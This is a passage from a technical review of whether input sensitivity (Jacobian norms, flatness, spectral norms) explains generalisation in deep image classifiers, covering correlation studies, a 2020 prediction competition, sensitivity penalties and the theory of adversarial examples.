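| 4 | 0.1 | 7 | 13% |
| 8 | 0.01 | 3 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 4 | 8% |

These six networks form 15 pairs, and in 12 of them the more sensitive network has the larger gap. But all 12 pairs differ in depth. When two networks have the same depth, the more sensitive one always has the smaller gap. Most of the overall agreement comes from depth, because adding layers lowers both sensitivity and the gap in these networks.

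### Ranking networks within each setting

Jiang and colleagues designed their comparison of more than 40 measures with this problem in mind. Their main set has 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01. With a fixed number of epochs, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could then have predicted the generalisation gap. They left out data augmentation because many networks trained with it could not reach that loss.

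Jiang and colleagues start from Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$, the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks in the same order as the generalisation gap, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. In the invented table, $\tau$ is 12/15 − 3/15 = 0.6. They then calculate $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, average the results for each setting, and average those across settings to get a score called $\Psi$. In the invented table, $\tau$ is 1 when only depth varies and −1 when only the learning rate varies, so $\Psi$ is 0. They calculate that a measure that ranked their networks perfectly by depth, and otherwise at random, would have a $\tau$ of 0.362 but a $\Psi$ of only 0.11.

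Their other control is conditional mutual information. For a random pair of networks, let $V_\mu$ record which one has the higher value of the measure, and $V_g$ which one has the larger gap. Let $U_S$ be the values of a set $S$ of settings in both networks. The score is

$$\hat{I} = \frac{I(V_\mu; V_g \mid U_S)}{H(V_g \mid U_S)},$$

where $I$ is the information that the measure gives about the gap when one already knows those settings, and $H$ is the uncertainty that there was to remove. A score of 0 means that the measure adds nothing, and 1 means that it settles which gap is larger. Jiang and colleagues try every set of up to two settings and keep the lowest score. The score ignores direction, so a measure that always ranked networks in the wrong order would also score 1.

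### The result for the input gradient

One measure they tested was the size of the input gradient. It appears only in the appendix tables, without a definition, so it is unclear whether they differentiated the loss or the logits. They presumably measured it at training points, since they do not allow measures to use validation data. The rank correlations with the generalisation gap were as follows.

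| Setting that varies | CIFAR-10, stopped at loss 0.01 | CIFAR-10, stopped at loss 0.1 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.62 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Weight decay | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Batch size | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Dropout | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Width | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Optimiser | 0.09 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Average ($\Psi$) | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
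| All networks pooled ($\tau$) | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

On SVHN, the pooled correlation for input sensitivity is 0.64, only slightly higher than the 0.62 from ranking the same networks by depth alone. The correlation averages about zero over the settings other than depth and dropout.

The result is better for CIFAR-10 networks trained to the lower loss. The correlation is positive for all seven settings, as it is for only three other measures in that table. The input gradient has a $\Psi$ of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for ranking the networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The input gradient is still somewhat informative when one knows two of the settings. Its information score falls from 0.104 to 0.043, which is roughly equivalent to a fall from 69 to 62 per cent of pairs ranked correctly.

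The weak result for the learning rate fits poorly with the explanation that large learning rates reduce errors by lowering input sensitivity. In these networks, larger learning rates usually gave smaller generalisation gaps, but the size of the input gradient barely tracked this effect or changed in the wrong direction. However, two-thirds of the networks used Adam or RMSProp, for which the link between learning rate and flatness is less clear, and a different definition of the gradient might give a different result.

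A measure of flatness did much better. It is based on the largest percentage by which one can change the weights, in the worst direction, before the training error reaches 10 per cent. Its $\Psi$ was 0.51 on CIFAR-10, and its correlation was 0.75 when only the learning rate varied. If flatness improved generalisation only by lowering input sensitivity, we would expect sensitivity to predict the gap at least as well. The result therefore suggests that flatness is also related to generalisation in some other way, although both measures only roughly approximate the quantities in the argument.

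The product of the layers' spectral norms, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, correlated negatively with the gap for every setting, with a $\Psi$ of −0.48. Deeper networks generalised better but had much larger products, because each layer contributes another factor. Since this bound can exceed the true constant by many orders of magnitude, the result is evidence against using the bound but not against the idea that smoother networks generalise better.

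Jiang and colleagues did not vary data augmentation or the share of wrong labels, which gave Novak and colleagues two of their clearest comparisons. Jiang and colleagues consider random labels an artificial way to produce differences in generalisation. Their results therefore apply to choices among ordinary training settings, where the differences are subtler.

### The 2020 competition

A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 posed the same problem. Entrants wrote programs that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number meant to predict the generalisation gap. The competition used 550 networks across eight tasks, all with nearly perfect training accuracy. The organisers scored entries by conditional mutual information, apparently multiplied by 100. An entry that ranks 77 per cent of pairs correctly would score about 23 on that scale.

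Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry, which multiplies two numbers. The first is the Davies–Bouldin index, which measures how well a layer of the network separates the classes. For two classes, let $S_i$ and $S_j$ be the typical distances of their examples from the class centres, and $M_{ij}$ the distance between the centres. The index averages

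$$\frac{S_i + S_j}{M_{ij}}$$

over pairs of classes, so it is low when the classes form tight, distant clusters. The second number is the network's error on mixed images. Natekar and Sharma average two training images of the same class, pixel by pixel, and check whether the network still predicts that class. This entry averaged 22.9 on the four tasks that decided the competition.

The runner-up, which Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021) describe in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, had a final score of 10.6. It alters training images, for example by flipping, cropping or brightening them, and adds a penalty when the predicted class changes. This penalty is largest for alterations that leave the texture mostly intact, such as flips. If the predicted class stays the same, the penalty is the change in the network's confidence.

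Natekar and Sharma mix images only in equal parts. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, vary the share of the second image from 0 to one half and plot the network's accuracy as the share grows. They then summarise the curve with a score like the Gini coefficient of income inequality. If $A(t)$ is the accuracy at a fraction $t$ of the maximum mixing, the score is

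$$G = 2\int_0^1\left(s - \int_0^s A(t)\,dt\right)ds.$$

A network whose accuracy stays at 100 per cent as mixing increases has a $G$ of 0. If accuracy falls steadily from 100 to 70 per cent, $G$ is 0.1. If it stays at 100 per cent for the first half of the mixing range and then falls steadily to 70, $G$ is 0.025. Testing only at maximum mixing would not reveal this difference, because accuracy there is 70 per cent in both cases.

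*Gi and Pal Scores* (Schiff, Quanz and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, compares this score with the winning entry on all eight tasks. CINIC-10 has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but more images.

| Task | Winning entry | Error on equal mixtures alone | Response curve, same-class mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 25.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 |
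| SVHN | 32.1 | 22.8 | 41.0 |
| CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 31.8 | 30.3 | 22.8 |
| CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 15.9 | 19.5 | 11.5 |
| Oxford Flowers | 44.0 | 35.3 | 40.6 |
| Oxford Pets | 12.6 | 10.0 | 16.8 |
| FashionMNIST | 9.2 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Average | 21.4 | 17.5 | 21.3 |

The response curve did about as well on average as the winner, without using class separation. But every measure's score in the table varied greatly between tasks, and all three were nearly useless for the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, so a good score on one collection of networks is weak evidence that a measure will work on another.

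### How these measures differ from a Jacobian norm

These results don't necessarily support input sensitivity. The measures all involve changing the input and watching the output, but the changes are far larger than those a Jacobian describes. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 gray levels, mixing two unrelated images in equal parts changes a typical pixel by about 42 gray levels. In the image encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested, the Jacobian's predictions typically became inaccurate before the change reached a third of a gray level.

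Mixing also moves an image in a specific direction, towards another real image, whereas a Jacobian norm averages over all directions, most of which lead away from anything that looks like a photograph. Schiff and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise, which is closer to what a Jacobian norm measures, and found that mixing predicted the generalisation gap better.

The labels also matter, because mixing within a class tests whether the network ignores differences that should not affect its answer. The Davies–Bouldin index improves when a network responds more strongly to differences between classes, as long as its response to differences within a class does not grow as much. A Jacobian norm penalises both kinds of response equally.

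Using labels also makes these measures similar to an ordinary test. A mixture of two cat images is in effect a new image with a known label, so counting errors on such mixtures gives an estimate of the test error. This helps predict generalisation but doesn't explain why the network classifies new images correctly. Natekar and Sharma point out that mixing can also reveal wrong labels in the training set. If one of two "cats" is really a dog, a network that has memorised the wrong label is likely to misclassify the mixture.

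The competition did include a measure closer to a Jacobian norm. Natekar and Sharma estimated how far an example is from the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$, using the output $h$ of a layer:

$$\frac{f_i - f_j}{\|\nabla_h f_i - \nabla_h f_j\|}$$

Like the margin bound from Sokolić and colleagues, this estimate does not depend on the scale of the logits. It scored 40.0 on SVHN, where a sharpness measure scored 15.9, but it scored only 1.9 on the VGG networks for CIFAR-10. A version that used mixed images averaged 13.9 on the four final tasks. Sensitivity relative to the logit difference can be informative, but the winning entry did better overall.

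### Fragile measures

A measure can also fail by changing when generalisation stays the same. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures are fragile in this way. They cite Jiang and colleagues and a later comparison by Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) as evidence that no single measure explains generalisation under every change to training.

Their main example is the path norm, which is calculated by squaring all the weights, feeding in an input of ones, and taking the square root of the summed outputs. They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST with increasing amounts of data. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the data increased. With Adam and the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and did not fall steadily. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.001, it was above 100,000. The test error was similar in all three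 cases. They also tried randomly changing some of the labels instead of varying the amount of data. With Adam, the path norm then rose with the share of wrong labels at one of these two learning rates and fell at the other.

They also compared pairs of networks whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other, across two datasets and three architectures. The path norm typically differed by a factor of 2.9 within a pair. The product of spectral norms differed by a factor of about $10^{28}$, but only 38 for the shallower Network in Network on CIFAR-10. The number of weights did not differ at all, but it is a poor guide to generalisation, so stability alone does not make a measure good.

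Zhang and Louis did not test a Jacobian norm or any other direct measure of input sensitivity, but we can work out how one would do on some of their tests without running an experiment.

One test uses networks with normalisation layers, whose outputs stay the same when all the weights grow by a common factor. Zhang and Louis prove that raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting the weight decay can make the weights of such a network keep growing while it computes exactly the same function at every step as in ordinary training. On MNIST, this raised the path norm by many orders of magnitude, while the test error barely changed. A Jacobian norm passes this test by construction because it depends only on the function the network computes.

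Another test rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way. The test error of a fully connected network stayed at about 3 per cent, because its architecture does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. The Jacobian norm should also pass this test, because rearranging the pixels only rearranges the columns of the Jacobian and leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged.

The correlation is harder to sustain after a network has fitted its training data. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.01, training accuracy reached 100 per cent after about 114 epochs, but the path norm kept rising. Zhang and Louis suggest that cross-entropy keeps enlarging the logits even after the predictions stop changing. Larger logits would raise the logit Jacobian norm and geometric complexity without changing the test error. It is unclear how large this effect would have been in their networks, because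 the inverse of the margin between the logits levelled off after an early drop.

Label noise may also be a problem. Zhang and Louis want a measure to respond consistently when the data become harder to learn, but wrong labels can raise or lower input sensitivity, depending on when one measures it and whether the network can fit the noise.

Jiang and colleagues compared networks at the same training loss, which makes the networks' confidence more similar. Dividing the Jacobian by the difference between the logits removes the effect of scaling all the logits by the same factor. Neither step removes the influence of depth or other settings, so a fair test of sensitivity also needs to control for these.

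## Does reducing sensitivity on purpose improve test accuracy?

A more direct test than comparing differently trained networks is to train the same network twice with the same data and settings, adding a penalty on input sensitivity to the loss in only one run. If the penalised network reliably makes fewer test errors, the penalty caused the improvement.

When a sensitivity penalty improves test accuracy, the lower sensitivity may not be the cause, because the penalty can also keep the network from fitting its training data or make it less confident. Suppose a two-class classifier has the logit $z = s\,(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ has length 1, and classifies every training example correctly with a margin of 1. Without a penalty, the cross-entropy keeps falling as $s$ grows. With a penalty of 0.01 times the logit's squared input gradient, or $0.01s^2$, $s$ stops growing at about 2.8. This limits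 the slope but leaves every decision unchanged. The penalty can reduce test errors only if it moves the boundary between the classes. It may do this because, once the slope is limited, the network can lower its loss further by moving the boundary away from the training points.

### The penalties

In each case, $L$ is the average training loss, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The oldest method is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991. It penalises the input gradient of the loss $\ell_i$ on each example:

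$$L + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\left\|\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial x_i}\right\|^2$$

Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, suggest that the strength of gradient regularization needed more careful tuning than that of other penalties because the gradient penalty fades as the network fits the training data.

The Jacobian penalty uses the outputs instead of the loss:

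$$L + \frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_i\|J(x_i)\|_F^2$$

Sokolić and colleagues apply the penalty to the probabilities, without the factor of ½. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) applies it to the logits, as do Dherin and colleagues, whose geometric complexity penalty is the same apart from a constant factor. The choice matters because a network can reduce the penalty on the probabilities just by enlarging its logits.

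Computing the Jacobian norm exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each of the $K$ classes. Hoffman and colleagues instead pick a random direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of outputs and use

$$\|J\|_F^2 = K\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\|v^TJ\|^2.$$

For example, if $J$ is a 2-by-2 matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its squared norm is 25. For $v = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, the squared length of $v^TJ$ is $9\cos^2\theta + 16\sin^2\theta$. This averages 12.5 over all $\theta$, and multiplying by $K = 2$ gives 25. In their MNIST experiments, one random direction per example worked as well as the exact calculation and made training take only about 1.3 times as long. For Sokolić and colleagues, the exact penalty made training take ten times as long, so for their largest networks they used a penalty that is faster to compute. It applies to the derivatives with respect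 to each layer's input, and so penalises sensitivity to the image only indirectly.

Yoshida and Miyato penalise the spectral norms $\sigma(W_l)$ of the layers' weight matrices, whose product limits the Lipschitz constant:

$$L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l \sigma(W_l)^2$$

This penalty does not depend on where the training points lie. For a convolutional layer, it uses the norm of a matrix of filter weights with one row per output channel. This norm can understate how much the layer amplifies its input. For example, a 3-by-3 filter of ones has a norm of 3, but it multiplies the values of a uniform image by 9.

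### Training with noise

Adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs has nearly the same effect as a Jacobian penalty. Take a network with one output and a squared loss, and add noise $\eta$ of variance $\sigma^2$ to each input coordinate. Expanding $f(x+\eta)$ to second order and averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+\eta)-y)^2 \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2(f(x)-y)\,\Delta f(x),$$

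where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ with respect to each input coordinate. The middle term is the Jacobian penalty. The last one, the curvature term, vanishes when the network fits the example exactly. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, argues that for the purposes of training one can replace the whole noise effect with a penalty on first derivatives alone.

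The curvature term can matter before the network fits its data. If $f(x) = x^2$ and the label at $x = 0$ is 1, the gradient and the Jacobian penalty are both zero at that point. The curvature term is $-2\sigma^2$, so noise lowers the loss. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) treats this term as unwanted and proposes adding noise only inside the Jacobian penalty, which then also penalises second derivatives. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) studies noise in the weights, where the same derivation drops a similar term, and reports that this term harms training.

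With cross-entropy, the equivalence is weaker. For a two-class classifier, the noise penalises the squared logit gradient multiplied by $p(1-p)/2$, so the penalty has little effect at confidently classified points.

### What the experiments found

The table compares image classifiers trained with and without a penalty. The last column gives the change in the number of test errors relative to the baseline.

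| Source | Penalty | Dataset | Training images | Baseline accuracy | Change in points | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolić and colleagues | Jacobian, probabilities | MNIST | 1,000 | 94.0% | +2.0 | −34% |
| Sokolić and colleagues | Jacobian, probabilities | MNIST | 50,000 | 99.1% | +0.3 | −28% |
| Sokolić and colleagues | Jacobian, probabilities | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 60.9% | +5.3 | −14% |
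| Sokolić and colleagues | Jacobian, probabilities | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 87.4% | +1.5 | −12% |
| Sokolić and colleagues | Layer by layer | ImageNet | About 1.3 million | 28.3% | +7.4 | −10% |
| Sokolić and colleagues | Layer by layer | ImageNet, augmented | About 1.3 million | 46.8% | +0.8 | −1% |
| Varga and colleagues | Jacobian, logits | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 55.6% | +3.6 | −8% |
| Varga and colleagues | Jacobian, logits | CIFAR-10, augmented | 50,000 | 93.7% | 0.0 at best | 0% |
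| Varga and colleagues | Double backpropagation | CIFAR-10, augmented | 50,000 | 93.7% | +0.4 at best | −7% |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Jacobian, logits | CIFAR-10 | 300 | 26.6% | +3.4 | −5% |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Jacobian, logits | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 76.8% | −1.4 | +6% |
| Yoshida and Miyato | Spectral norm | CIFAR-10, batches of 64 | 50,000 | 89.8% | +0.6 | −6% |
| Yoshida and Miyato | Spectral norm | CIFAR-10, batches of 4,096 | 50,000 | 85.8% | +2.7 | −19% |

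The MNIST baseline includes weight decay. The augmented results from Varga and colleagues come from single runs, and each is the best result from seven penalty strengths. All the networks in the table are convolutional, so these results do not show whether the penalties help transformers.

Penalties usually improved test accuracy, but by fewer percentage points when there was more training data, partly because the baselines had fewer errors left to remove. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments by Sokolić and colleagues, the penalty removed almost as large a share of the errors with 50,000 images as with the smallest training set. They also tested hand-gesture classifiers on people who were not in the training set. The gain on this test rose from 1.1 points with 2,000 images to 1.7 with 50,000, perhaps because more pictures of the same six people do little to improve accuracy on new people.

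Data augmentation reduced the benefit much more clearly, cutting the penalty's gain in test accuracy on ImageNet from 7.4 points to 0.8. Without augmentation, the penalty narrowed the generalisation gap from 61.5 to 23.8 points, but 30.3 points of that reduction came from lower training accuracy. The change in the gap alone would therefore greatly overstate how much the penalty helped.

Spectral norm regularisation gave better test accuracy than no penalty in all eight of Yoshida and Miyato's comparisons, and better accuracy than weight decay in six. Weight decay did better in the other two, which both used CIFAR-100 and small batches. For every combination of network and dataset, spectral norm regularisation improved accuracy over no penalty by at least as much with large batches as with small ones. This fits the earlier finding that large batches produce more sensitive networks, which would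 leave more sensitivity for the penalty to remove.

Dherin and colleagues also found that test accuracy rose with the strength of their penalty. On MNIST they trained five networks per strength, but on CIFAR-10 they trained only one and stopped before accuracy had peaked. On CIFAR-10, the penalty may therefore have made the network learn faster without raising the accuracy it would eventually reach.

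### Is lower sensitivity the reason?

If lower sensitivity were the main reason for the gains, larger reductions should generally bring larger gains. Hoffman and colleagues measured the logit Jacobian norm at test points for several methods, using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images:

| Method | Jacobian norm | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 115.1 | 76.8% |
| Weight decay | 29.4 | 77.8% |
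| Dropout | 184.2 | 80.7% |
| Jacobian penalty | 4.0 | 75.4% |

Dropout gave the highest accuracy and the highest sensitivity. The Jacobian penalty made the network almost 30 times less sensitive but slightly less accurate. On the full MNIST training set, the same penalty reduced the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy rose only from 98.9 to 99.0 per cent. Some of these differences in the norm may reflect the scale of the logits. Even so, a large reduction in sensitivity does not guarantee a noticeable gain in accuracy.

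When reducing sensitivity does improve accuracy, lower confidence may explain part of the gain. Varga and colleagues tested a penalty that discourages confident predictions without using input gradients. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it raised accuracy by 2.7 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the Jacobian penalty. With 2,000 MNIST images, it gave less than half the gain. Combining double backpropagation with the confidence penalty worked better on MNIST than either alone, so lower confidence probably does not explain the whole effect.

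### When the penalty is too strong

A strong enough Jacobian penalty pushes the network towards a constant function. Such a function has zero input sensitivity, but with ten equally common classes it is right only 10 per cent of the time. The best penalty strength lies between zero and that extreme and depends on the amount of data, as a linear example shows.

Suppose the correct answer is $w^*\cdot x$, where $w^*$ has length 1, and the inputs have $p$ uncorrelated coordinates with a mean square of 1. If the labels contain noise of variance $s^2$, least squares finds $w^*$ plus a random error with a mean squared length of $b = ps^2/n$. For a linear model, the Jacobian penalty is the same as weight decay. Adding $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the mean squared loss divides the fitted weights by $1+\lambda$, and the expected squared error on new inputs, not counting label noise, becomes

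$$\frac{\lambda^2 + b}{(1+\lambda)^2}.$$

The best penalty strength is $\lambda = b$, which lowers the error from $b$ to $b/(1+b)$. If $b = 1$, the best strength is 1 and the error falls from 1 to 0.5. With ten times as much data, $b$ is 0.1, so the best strength is also 0.1, and it lowers the error only from 0.1 to 0.091. Keeping the strength at 1, which halved the error on the smaller dataset, would nearly triple the error on the larger one, from 0.1 to 0.275.

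This may be why the penalty hurt in the full CIFAR-10 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues. At every training-set size, they used the penalty strength they had chosen for MNIST, and the penalty helped with 10 to 300 images but not with 50,000. Varga and colleagues likewise found that strengthening the logit penalty from 0.0001 to 0.03 lowered accuracy on augmented CIFAR-10 from 93.7 to 92.5 per cent.

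### Slopes between the training points

A Jacobian penalty acts only at the training points, so a network could satisfy it by being flat at those points and steep between them. Varga and colleagues tested this by training a network to fit a sine curve from 100 noisy points. The penalty made the fitted function smoother everywhere, and the best strength cut the test error by a factor of ten. A penalty ten times stronger made the error 4.5 times as large as with no penalty.

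They also trained the network on pairs of points 0.001 apart with the same label, to see whether it could represent a function that was flat at each training point and jumped in between. It could, so limited capacity does not explain why the penalised network didn't learn such a function. This suggests that gradient descent does not reduce the penalty in this way, at least with one-dimensional inputs.

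*Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* shows how penalising the average squared slope over the whole input space (the Dirichlet energy) can fail. The paper studies models built from products of one-dimensional splines, which are smoothly joined polynomial pieces. These models can fit the training data almost perfectly with an exponentially small energy, by varying mostly near the training points.

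The paper's solution is to integrate the squared slope only over a small cube $B_\rho(x_i)$ around each training point, extending a distance $\rho$ in every coordinate:

$$L + \lambda\sum_i\int_{B_\rho(x_i)}\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\,dx$$

This helps, for example, with 1,000 training points in a ten-dimensional unit cube and $\rho = 0.1$. A function with a slope of 1 everywhere has a total energy of 1. A function that is zero except for a spike of height 1 filling the small cube around each training point has a slope of 10 in those cubes, but they are so small that its total energy is only about 0.01. The global penalty is therefore lower for the spiky function. Inside the small cubes, the smooth function's energy is only about 0.0001, compared with about 0.01 for the spiky one, so the local penalty is lower for the smooth function.

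In the paper's experiments, regularisation consistently helped the spline models but helped neural networks less. These results are therefore not yet strong evidence that penalising sensitivity around training points improves neural networks.

### Augmentation reduces sensitivity only in chosen directions

Jacobian penalties and independent pixel noise discourage sensitivity in every direction, including those that distinguish classes. Data augmentation discourages sensitivity only to changes that should not affect the answer, such as shifts and flips. Suppose $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and only $x_1$ matters for the correct answer. The Jacobian penalty is proportional to $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$ and pushes both slopes towards zero. If we instead add random changes of variance $\tau^2$ to $x_2$ and keep the labels the same, the expected squared loss rises by $16\tau^2$. This pushes the slope along $x_2$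 towards zero without penalising the useful slope along $x_1$.

One can also add this preference directly to the loss. TangentProp, a 1991 method described by Varga and colleagues, penalises the derivative only along selected directions, such as the direction in which an image changes as it starts to rotate. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) applies a similar idea by adapting noise to the geometry of the data.

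A derivative describes the effect of very small changes to an input, but augmentation can also use much larger ones. A flipped photograph may be far from the original in pixel space, and training on both teaches the network to give them the same label without requiring its output to stay constant between them. The flipped copy is also an extra labelled example, so some of the benefit of augmentation may come from the additional data rather than from lower sensitivity.

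The ImageNet results from Sokolić and colleagues suggest that it matters a lot in which directions sensitivity is reduced. The network trained with only the Jacobian penalty reached 59.5 per cent accuracy on training images and 35.7 per cent on test images. The network trained with only augmentation reached 59.9 per cent and 46.8 per cent. The training accuracies may not be strictly comparable, because augmented images are harder to classify, but the test accuracies still differ by 11 points.

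## Why do networks that generalise still fail on tiny chosen perturbations?

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly, in a carefully chosen way, so that an otherwise accurate classifier gets it wrong. An altered photograph can look the same as the original to a person. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep networks are extremely vulnerable to such changes, but Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) note in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that the reason is still unclear.

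Adversarial examples are an obvious objection to explaining generalisation by input sensitivity. If networks do well on new images because small changes to the input have little effect on their outputs, a tiny perturbation should not change their answers.

### Random and chosen changes

Networks that generalise can still fail on tiny chosen perturbations partly because the worst small change affects the output far more than a typical one. A small change of length $r$ in a random direction moves the output by about $r\|J\|_F/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. A change of the same length in the worst direction moves it by $r$ times the spectral norm of $J$, its largest singular value. With a single output, the spectral norm equals the Jacobian norm $\|J\|_F$, so the worst change has about $\sqrt{d}$ times the effect of a random one. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$,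 that factor is 55. With ten outputs, it is between 18 and 55.

Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 2 at some image and an input gradient of length 1. If the pixel values have variance 1, the image has a length of about 55. A random change of length 2 moves the logit by only about 0.04. A change of the same length against the gradient lowers it to 0, the boundary between the classes. Spread evenly over the image, that change is about 2 gray levels per pixel value.

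*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 input coordinates where a linear classifier is at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to chosen changes. An attacker does not need full control over the direction of the change. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that if the attacker can only use a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space, the shortest change that alters a linear classifier's decision grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/m}$. If $m$ is 1 per cent of $d$, the change is only about ten times as long.

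This explains how a network can withstand noise and still be fragile, but it does not fully answer the objection. For a single output, the Jacobian norm is the slope in the worst direction, so a small enough norm would rule out adversarial examples wherever the linear approximation holds. The existence of adversarial examples shows that accurate networks are not insensitive in absolute terms. However, most of the evidence for the third claim shows only that less sensitive networks tend to make fewer errors than more sensitive ones. That can be true even if chosen changes can fool all of them, because nobody picks ordinary test images to fool a particular network.

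### Training can lead to fragile networks

Vardi and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow with a logistic or exponential loss. Earlier work had shown that, once such a network classifies its training data well enough, the direction of its weights approaches one that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for the problem

$$\min_w \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i,$$

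where the labels $y_i$ are ±1. Training therefore favours small weights relative to the outputs, which one might expect to make the network robust.

Vardi and colleagues give an example in which smaller weights make a network fragile. The training set has $d$ inputs, each equal to $\sqrt{d}$ in one coordinate and zero in the others, and half are labelled +1. Networks A and B each have one ReLU unit per training input, with output weights of ±1, and fit every label exactly. The lengths below are for $d = 3{,}072$, so every input has length about 55.

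| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight of each unit | $2/\sqrt{d}$ | $1/\sqrt{d}$ |
| Bias of each unit | −1 | 0 |
| Input gradient at a training point | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| Input gradient after a short random step | 0.036 | about 0.71 |
| Length of change needed to flip the answer | at least 27.7 | less than 2.9 |

In network A, the negative biases keep all but one unit well below threshold. In network B, the other units are exactly at threshold, so a chosen change can switch on all 1,536 units of the opposite class. Each contributes very little, but together they reverse the answer. A random change of the same length moves network B's output by only about 0.03, because the contributions of the two classes nearly cancel.

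The gradients in the table follow the usual convention that a ReLU's derivative is zero at its threshold. Under this convention, the fragile network has the smaller Jacobian norm at the training points, so it appears less sensitive. Measuring the norm a short step away from those points reverses the ranking and is more informative.

Their theorem covers training inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another. With $m$ such inputs and both classes well represented, a perturbation of length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ flips the answer on every training example. The same vector, up to its sign, works for every example and every network that training might reach, whatever the network's width. For random inputs, the theorem covers only about $\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples. In experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, a single small perturbation still flipped the answer on nearly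 all of them, but the labels were random, so the networks could not have generalised.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network can generalise well and still be fragile. The data form $k$ round Gaussian clusters, each with a single label, whose centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular. With at least $k(\ln d)^2$ training examples, or about 64 per cluster for $d = 3{,}072$, gradient flow that reaches a low training loss produces a two-layer network with low test error. Yet a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips this network's answer on almost any new example. Another two-layer network is also accurate, but flipping its answer takes a change longer than $\sqrt{d}/8$.

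A linear classifier shows why the number of clusters matters. Let $f(x) = w\cdot x$, where $w$ is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by $d$. If the centres are exactly perpendicular, the output at each centre is its label. The gradient has length $\sqrt{k/d}$, so a change of length $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to reach the boundary. This classifier responds to all $k$ cluster directions, while the robust network responds only to the direction of the input's own cluster. Frei and colleagues show that the trained ReLU networks behave like the linear classifier in this respect.

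The theorem requires very high dimensions unless the clusters are extremely tight. For $d = 3{,}072$ and exactly perpendicular centres, its assumptions allow at most nine clusters with a radius of about 1. Then $\sqrt{d/k}$ is 18, which is longer than the 7 guaranteed for the robust network, so the theorem does not show a difference between the two networks. Shrinking the clusters to single points would allow about 307 of them, but new examples would then almost certainly be copies of training examples. With a million coordinates and about 1,800 clusters of radius 1, the two lengths are 24 and 125, ignoring the unknown constant in the first. The result therefore describes a possible mechanism but does not directly predict how image classifiers behave.

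Still, it shows that a network can generalise well without being as insensitive to its input as possible. Frei and colleagues add that when the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour method is also accurate on these data and much more robust than the trained network.

### When training leads to robust networks

Fragility is not inevitable for clustered data. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, change the activation function in a nearly identical setting, with $K$ clusters whose centres are perpendicular and have length 1. They conjecture that ordinary ReLU networks that start from very small weights learn only the average direction of each class. If each cluster centre lies along its own coordinate axis, the classifier is then

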